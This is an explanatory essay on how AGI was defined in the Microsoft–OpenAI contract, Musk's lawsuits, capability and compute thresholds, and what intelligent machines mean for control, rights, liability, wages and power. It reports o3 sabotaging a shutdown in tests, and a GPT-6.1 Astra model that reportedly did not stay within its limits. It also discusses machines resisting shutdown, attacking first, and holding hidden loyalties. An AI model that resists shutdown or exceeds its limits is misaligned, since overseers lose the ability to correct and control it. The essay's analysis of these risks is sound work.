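When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. In nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system.

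| Terms from | Who decided | Test for AGI | What a declaration would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforms humans at most paid work | Microsoft's rights to the new system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's consent for the profit test | Able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to the new system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unpublished | Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods |
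| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

OpenAI's directors had no duty to Microsoft's shareholders, so in principle they could declare AGI and withhold it from Microsoft. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers to train its next model, and a declaration would have put both at risk. Microsoft had strong reasons to deny that AGI had arrived, but it had no vote on the matter. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. That worry became more reasonable as OpenAI found other backers, because OpenAI then had less to lose by offending Microsoft.

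*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from year to year. The oddest version came from a 2023 agreement that The Information described in December 2024. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any declaration based on profits, although OpenAI's board could separately declare AGI under the charter's definition.

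The profit test made sense as a way to protect an investor. Microsoft could expect its full return before it lost anything, and because OpenAI was losing money, a declaration looked years away. But the test has little to do with intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, while a machine that could do any job might earn nothing if its owner kept it for internal research. Microsoft and OpenAI would then have had to argue about how much the machine could have earned.

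In October 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise lapse in 2030.

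This gave OpenAI a clear financial reason to declare. According to press reports, Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI's finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025. At those figures, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion a year, not counting payments from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft would have lost the same amount. Its stake of about 27% in OpenAI would have recovered at most $1.1 billion of that, so it still had a reason to hope the panel would reject a declaration.

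Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, thought the board's old power to decide was a huge conflict of interest and that the panel was an improvement. But he wondered who its members were and how they could define AGI when nobody else could. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a false declaration but could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it.

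On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition.

Two months later the trigger was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. Foley (2026) read it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports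 that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract.

Both companies got something more useful than a right that depended on a disputed word. OpenAI could sell through any cloud company without first proving that it had built AGI, and Microsoft no longer had to fear that a declaration would stop the payments it received. So when Greg Brockman suggested in September that AGI might have arrived with Astra, his remark changed nothing between the two companies. Under the October terms, it could have started a dispute over about $14 billion a year, if reports that OpenAI's annual revenue was near $70 billion are right.

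### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) argued that OpenAI had promised to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, that Microsoft's licence covered only earlier technology, and that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm". If all three claims were true, OpenAI had no right to license GPT-4 to Microsoft. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" (quoted in Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*).

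Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a graduate-school test of verbal reasoning, and had got 77% on an exam for wine waiters. He also quoted the Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI. Musk described AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", a much weaker test than the licence's, which required a highly autonomous system that beat people at most paid work. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job without supervision, and GPT-4 was far from meeting the licence's test.

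Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs, but that people still did a "staggeringly high" share of the work compared with the model. Axios' *Memos* (2024) also quotes him as saying that an AGI would be able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges". The charter doesn't include that second requirement, which has become a poor reason for denying that AGI exists, because by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was itself announcing solutions to old mathematical problems. His first point still holds, since people continue to do most paid work.

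Musk also thought OpenAI would never admit to having AGI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days, and most of the directors then left. Musk claimed that Altman and Microsoft had picked the new directors, who would therefore have "every reason to delay" a declaration. He compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, because it would always be a day away. His reasoning about the clause was good, but he had also founded a rival AI company that would have benefited if Microsoft had lost its licence.

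In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pushes Back Against Claims in Musk Lawsuit*, Seth Kugler, a lawyer who specialises in corporate governance and AI, said that Musk would have to show that GPT-4 was AGI to prove that licensing it was a breach, and expected this to be very difficult. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. In August he sued again in federal court and widened the claim. In the text published in legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asks for a ruling that GPT-4, two of its successors and OpenAI's other "next generation" language models were all AGI.

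The federal case became a dispute over broken promises. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of Musk's claims but let his fraud claims continue, according to Courthouse News. In January 2026 she let a jury decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports. The Information described AGI as the obvious issue that the trial avoided. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

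On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026).

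Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI. That was probably better for everyone, including Musk, because a judge would have had to choose between definitions that researchers had argued about for twenty years. The choice would have decided who could sell the world's most popular AI model.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Unlike the clause, the charter promise depends on what somebody else builds. OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a final race in which nobody had time for safety, and said it would settle the details case by case.

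OpenAI itself makes that forecast, chooses which definition of AGI to use, and judges whether the rival is safety-conscious. Suppose its staff think a rival has a 60% chance of building, within two years, a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, but only a 20% chance of building one that outperforms people at most paid work. OpenAI should stop competing if the first system counts as AGI, but it can carry on if only the second does, as the charter's own definition says.

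A declaration by OpenAI would also affect its promise to help a rival project, which applies only if that project gets close to AGI first. If OpenAI has already built AGI, the promise no longer requires it to help anyone. A company that wanted to escape such a promise would therefore have a reason to declare early. There is no evidence that Brockman had this in mind.

The promise still seems to stand on paper. Willison found in April 2026 that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019, and OpenAI has not announced that it has withdrawn the commitment. But the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, and it has never publicly named a rival that it would help. Anthropic looks like an obvious candidate, yet OpenAI has kept competing with it. In September 2026 Altman agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading companies should "pace the frontier",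 and he promised to match Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which is much less than stopping.

It would be hard to make OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing. Nobody paid for the promise, no rival is a party to it, and even Musk, a co-founder, has spent a long time in court over OpenAI's early commitments without getting a decision on them. If two leading companies did agree to stop competing, competition authorities might also question them about it.

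### Triggers that measure something

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Many of these bonds define the disaster by a measurement, such as the air pressure in a hurricane, so nobody has to argue about whether the storm was bad enough. But a destructive storm may not meet the definition. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl devastated parts of Jamaica, but the pressure didn't fall far enough to trigger the country's $150 million bond.

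The European Union's AI Act uses a measurement too, and doesn't depend on the term AGI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A common approximation for the number of operations is

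C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is impossible with any definition of AGI. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek's V3, released five months after Llama 3.1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore covered Llama 3.1 but not V3, even though V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

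The problem gets worse with time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once required 2 × 10^25 operations would require an eighth as many after two years, or 2.5 × 10^24, and drop below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses after training, which made a large difference to o3's scores on the grid puzzles. The Act addresses some of these problems by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold or change the number, and by allowing a developer to argue that a model above it is harmless.

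Developers' own safety frameworks are tied more closely to what people fear, because specific dangerous abilities trigger them. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development.

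OpenAI applied these levels to Astra in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out a Critical rating and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later Brockman made his remarks about AGI, which did not require anyone to act. People who disagreed about whether Astra was AGI could still agree that a model this good at breaking into computers needed restrictions.

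Capability thresholds have their own weaknesses. Testers can underestimate a model. Anyone who had seen only Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would have done so, because it scored 98.6% with a different harness. Testers also find only the dangers they look for. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. That is a fault in the model's behavior, and a capability threshold might not have caught it.

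The biggest weakness of a company's framework is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. It no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had a reason, since a pause by one company may just let a less careful one overtake it, but the pledge was supposed to apply in that situation. The AI Act is harder to change because a company can't do it alone.

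### "Super Intelligence" in Washington and Beijing

On 29 September 2026 the US government adopted a stronger term than AGI when Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

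None of the reported commitments takes effect when superintelligence arrives, so the signatories could agree to them without deciding whether it had. This is an improvement on the AGI clause. The auditor could matter most if the companies give it real access and let it report what it finds. The name adds nothing to these duties, as Drew McDermott's renaming test shows. An "Accord on Auditing AI Companies" would have the same contents, and far fewer people would think the president had confirmed that superintelligence exists.

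Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both governments had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments committed to talk again by November and to tell each other about incidents, but they agreed to no limits.

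Governments that have only promised to talk can use different names for the subject. If they ever agreed to limit superintelligence, they would need a definition that inspectors could apply in the other country's data centres. Computing power would probably be the easiest thing to check, because large numbers of chips and their electricity use are hard to hide. But a computing threshold would cover less each year, as the European Commission's does, unless both governments kept agreeing to lower it.

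## What a truly intelligent machine would mean for its owners and for society

If a company declares that AGI has arrived and is right, the consequences depend on the kind of machine it has built, because "truly intelligent" can mean several things. A machine has intelligence if it can solve problems in many fields. It has agency if it pursues goals of its own, making plans and sticking to them despite obstacles. It has sentience if it can feel, so that its existence can go well or badly for the machine itself.

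Something can have some of these properties without the others. A bee pursues its own goals and may well feel something, but it can't do intellectual work such as accounting. A machine that answered every question as well as an expert but did nothing between questions would be intelligent with hardly any agency.

| Property | What it makes possible | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The machine does work that people are paid for | Wages and the power of owners |
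| Agency | The machine does things nobody ordered | Control and legal liability |
| Sentience | People can wrong the machine | Ownership |

Most declarations claim only intelligence. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also requires autonomy, but a system could work for a month without supervision and still have no goals except those its owner gave it. None of the leading definitions requires sentience.

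### Wiener's slave and the bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) compares the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder. Wiener wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and who always obeys, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought many Greek philosophers enslaved in ancient Rome must have ended up controlling their less intelligent masters.

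Wiener made the comparison in a single paragraph, but his reasons for it run through the whole article:

1. An owner gains most from an intelligent machine when it finds ways of doing a job that the owner would not have found.
2. The owner therefore can't predict what it will do, and may take longer to understand its actions than it takes to carry them out.
3. To correct the machine, the owner has to notice that something is wrong while there is still time to stop it.
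4. So the more useful the machine's intelligence is, the less its owner controls what it does.

His evidence for the second step was a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM had written to play checkers. It examined past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as mobility and captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

The third step is a reply to Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The owner has to know which moments are strategic. Wiener compared an owner without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body.

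His business example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a vast stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A faster machine makes the same delay more expensive. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 20 cents each and sells 60,000. After 180 days, the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles that cost him $1.44 million. If a faster machine makes a million a day, with the same sales and cost per bottle, he has 169 million unsold bottles that cost him nearly $34 million.

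Wiener concluded that an owner who can't intervene in time had better be sure the purpose he gives the machine is the one he really wants. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation for their son's death. He thought fail-safe devices would help only against dangers that engineers had already recognised.

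### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a British stationician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, thought that the rewards and the risks could both be far greater. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. People would soon fall far behind. They would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out that condition.

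The condition is close to circular. An owner could trust a machine's advice about controlling it only if the machine were already docile, and then much of the problem would already be solved. Otherwise, people would need a way to check the advice without trusting the machine. They can do that with a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, because a small program checks every step. Nobody has a program that can check a machine's claim that its successor will do as it is told.

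Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines which took over science might bring about a utopia or exterminate the human race, and that people should give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) guessed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that this would all happen in 1978. He noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also worried that rival machines would come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations.

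By 1998 he was less hopeful, and wrote in an autobiographical note that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should perhaps be "extinction".

### Does intelligence lead to disobedience?

Wiener's Greek slave threatens his master because he has wishes of his own, while the bottle factory has no wishes and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to. The factory example therefore supports Wiener's point about speed and badly chosen goals, but it does not show that intelligent machines will disobey.

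Samuel wrote in a September 1960 reply in *Science* that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any apparent intentions come from its programmer (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Wiener had once held a similar view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as saying in 1952 that the danger was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

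Samuel also thought that Wiener's later fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That was fair about the computers of 1981, but they weren't the machines Wiener had been most worried about. Samuel's argument from 1960 is also weaker now, because no programmer writes the rules that a modern language model follows. Developers train the model on enormous numbers of examples and then have to test it to find out how it behaves.

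Bostrom (2012) offers a better objection to Wiener in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. One such goal is to do whatever its owner would want. If the thesis is right, a brilliant machine could have that goal and would obey its owner, so complete intelligence and complete subservience are compatible.

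This is little comfort to an owner, because the thesis doesn't explain how to build the obedient machine and it allows for equally intelligent machines with the wrong goal. Bostrom also argues for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would often seek the same things to achieve them, such as resources and their own continued operation. If the machine in the bottle factory had agency and wanted only to make bottles, it would have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, even without pride or a love of freedom, because it can't make bottles when it is off.

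Some tests have found behaviour like this. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The model may simply have learned in training to put finishing the task above everything else, but Bostrom's argument is about goals of that sort.

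Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think reason rules out certain goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony on Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Perhaps a very intelligent machine would give up goals like that. But a machine that could reject foolish goals might also reject its owner's, which would make Wiener right for a different reason.

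Wiener was therefore probably wrong that intelligence and obedience can't be combined, but right that combining them is hard and that mistakes do more harm as machines improve. OpenAI has already had to shelve one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that reportedly did not reliably stay within its limits.

### Whether anyone may own it

Calling an intelligent machine a "slave" is only a figure of speech if the machine has no interests of its own. If it has moral status, its owner faces the harder question of whether owning it is wrong.

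In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if two beings deserve different moral consideration, there must be some relevant difference between them. They argue that an AI could exist that was like a person in every relevant way, with the same kinds of feelings, plans and relationships, and that it would deserve the same consideration as a person. They don't think being artificial matters in itself.

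Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an owner who builds a humanlike robot for $1,000 and maintains it for $10 a month. After a couple of years, he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he replies that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. Parents can't say that to a child, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think makers would owe such a robot more than they owe a human stranger. But their argument is about possible machines, and someone who thinks feelings require a living body will deny that any machine could be like a person in every relevant way.

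An owner might try to avoid the problem by building a machine that loves to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended this, arguing that a robot that wants to do the chores gets what it wants by doing them. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that it would be wrong to create a being with the moral status of a person and design it to value itself too little. If they are right, an owner who perfectly solved Wiener's control problem for a humanlike machine might have wronged the machine in the process.

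Moral status does not always rule out ownership. The law treats dogs and pigs as property but forbids people to be cruel to them. Under similar limits, people might own a machine with the feelings of a mouse, but owning one with the feelings of a person would literally be slavery.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argued that because people design robots and choose their goals, they should not build any to which they would have obligations. For example, she has suggested backing up robots' memories so that nobody would have to choose between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. She later regretted the word "slaves" because of its human history. She meant that robots should be tools and never beings that a person could enslave.

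Her policy would spare everyone a lot of trouble, but it requires developers to know which designs would have moral status. It also fails if general intelligence can't be built without sentience.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", though they do not claim that any system is sentient. They think either property might be enough for moral status. If agency alone is enough, even a machine that feels nothing could have claims on its owner. The paper recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their models and prepare policies for treating them properly.

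Anthropic has acted on some of this, though it still owns Claude and sells its work. It has a research programme on model welfare, has let some Claude models end abusive conversations, and has promised to preserve the models it releases for as long as the company exists. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave. In it, the company calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain and admits that Claude can't quit as a person can and doesn't get paid. It also asks Claude not to undermine human efforts to correct it or shut it down.

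Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, thinks that research on model welfare is premature and dangerous. In an August 2025 essay, he wrote that developers should build AI for people, not to be a person. He saw no evidence that current models were conscious, but he worried that models that merely seemed conscious would lead people to campaign for the models' rights. He later said that only biological beings can be conscious, a much stronger claim that many philosophers reject.

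Both companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic may attract customers with a model that seems to have an inner life, and the AI Microsoft owns would be worth less if it had rights. Suleyman is right that developers shouldn't train models to claim feelings, because people would then learn nothing from the claims. But people would learn nothing from trained denials either.

### Laws on legal personhood

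Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and forbid them to marry or own property.

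A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties in its own name. Companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River are legal persons, although a company can't feel pain. Legislators who deny personhood to AI are therefore deciding who can sue, own property and owe debts. They can settle that by a vote, but the Ohio bill tries to settle whether a machine has feelings, which a vote can't determine.

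In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament opposed giving AI legal personality.

### Who answers for the machine

Wiener suspected that some people liked machines partly because they could blame them for dangerous decisions. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. The airline later argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

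California has barred a similar defence since January 2026. Companies there that develop, modify or use AI can no longer argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the European Union, makers of defective software, including AI, face the same liability as makers of other defective products if the software is put on the market on or after 9 December 2026.

These rules help a victim find someone to sue, but winning may still be difficult. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. By Wiener's reasoning, people want an intelligent machine partly because it does things they can't foresee. The machine may therefore hurt somebody even though its owner wasn't negligent.

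Lawmakers could make owners pay for any harm their machines cause, even if the owners were careful, a rule called strict liability. This seems fair because owners also keep the profits, but it gives them too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than they have. If a company worth $20 billion runs a 1% annual risk of causing $200 billion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. It therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance could close some of that gap.

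Roman law had rules for Wiener's example, the slave. If a slave damaged someone's property, the owner could pay compensation or hand over the slave. Owners could also give a slave a fund for doing business, known as a *peculium*, and usually owed the slave's creditors no more than it contained. A similar fund for machines would guarantee victims some money, but it could protect owners from paying the rest. In 2017 Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that making AI systems legal persons could leave victims suing a machine that has no money to pay them.

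In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AGIs with goals of their own the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Their aim is to protect people, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether machines can feel.

They begin with a conflict in which each side has reason to fear the other. People can switch off or retrain a machine whose goals they dislike, so the machine has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to act sooner. With invented numbers, mutual peace is worth 3 to each side. An attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

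Trade changes the calculation, because an attack now costs the attacker all the later years of trade. If peace brings each side 3 every year, and an attack brings 5 once and then 1 a year of continuing conflict, peace is the better choice when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance each year that the relationship lasts another year. This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. But a machine without rights can't count on future trade, because its owner can take back whatever it has earned. Salib and Goldstein think that enforceable contracts and property rights would give it a reason to keep the peace.

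The argument depends on the machine needing people. If it became strong enough to take 3 or more a year by force, no δ below 1 would make peace the better choice. The proposal might therefore work for an AGI roughly as capable as people but fail for a superintelligence, when people would need the proposal most. Machines could also use their rights to acquire enough wealth and computing power to stop needing people. But a machine with property could compensate its victims.

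### Wages when the worker is a machine

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whether or not it had feelings. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the economic conditions of slavery. He expected the new machines to become established within ten to twenty years and to cause so much unemployment that the Great Depression would seem "a pleasant joke". He thought the resulting depression could ruin even the companies that had automated, though an industrialist could make a quick profit and get out before the crash.

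Wiener's unemployment forecast failed badly. American unemployment stayed below 8% throughout the 1950s and 1960s. But he was writing about machines that could replace only low-level judgement, so displaced workers could find jobs that needed more than that. Displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move to if a machine could do most paid work, as OpenAI's charter requires of an AGI.

A rough calculation shows how low wages might fall. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what the human brain does. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about that many, and companies could rent one for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. If software ever used the chip as well as people use their brains, no employer would have a financial reason to pay a person much more than that for thinking. The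 American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. Carlsmith's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so the cost might be a few cents or a few hundred dollars an hour.

Economists usually reply by citing comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre. For the same reason, if chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But this shows only that people could find work at some wage, which might be too low to live on. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the value of muscle power had already fallen that low, since nobody could generate enough energy in a day to pay for that day's food.

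*We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models a long run in which computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Wages then settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero, although the economy continues to grow. The model doesn't estimate how long this takes. Physical work may take longer to automate, and many people would still want a human priest or footballer. Today's layoffs are poor evidence for or against this outcome, because many employers have made them before AI could do the work.

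### Power without subordinates

In 1947 Wiener wrote that his new science was contributing to the concentration of power, and that he had only "a very slight hope" that the good it did would outweigh this. He explained part of the worry in *God and Golem, Inc.* He thought powerful people grow impatient with subordinates who are unpredictable or answer back, and that a machine would give them a servant that never objected.

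Subordinates can stop a coup by refusing orders. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Someone with an army of intelligent, obedient machines would not need anyone's consent. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest models. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

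The better an owner solves the control problem, the more power that owner has over everyone else. A machine that sometimes refused orders would be less useful to its owner, but it might protect the public from that owner. Competition between several owners could also limit what any one of them could do. Good's plan for a single machine under the United Nations would remove that competition, and people would then have to worry about who controlled the United Nations.

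Wiener thought automation would force people to rethink how they value one another. He told U.S. News & World Report, "We can no longer value a man by the jobs he does." He also said that automation was no longer compatible with laissez-faire, because a factory could now easily make more than the whole market could consume. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge made a more playful proposal, printed straight after Good's 1962 essay. He wrote that being unemployed is harder than most jobs, and that society should therefore pay the unemployed so well that people would gladly give up half their income to have a job.

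In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. Landowners would pay a similar tax on privately held land. If the companies were worth $50 trillion, they would contribute $1.25 trillion a year, or $5,000 for each of 250 million adults. The payments would grow with the companies, so people would gain from automation even if they lost their jobs. But the fund would not help people outside the United States, such as a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's machine.

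Under the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world economy. The promise is easier to obtain while such profits are unlikely, because it costs companies little. Enforcing it later against what might be the richest company in history would be harder. Owners might also become powerful enough to stop governments from collecting a tax, so either arrangement would have to be in place before the machines exist.

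### The consistency test

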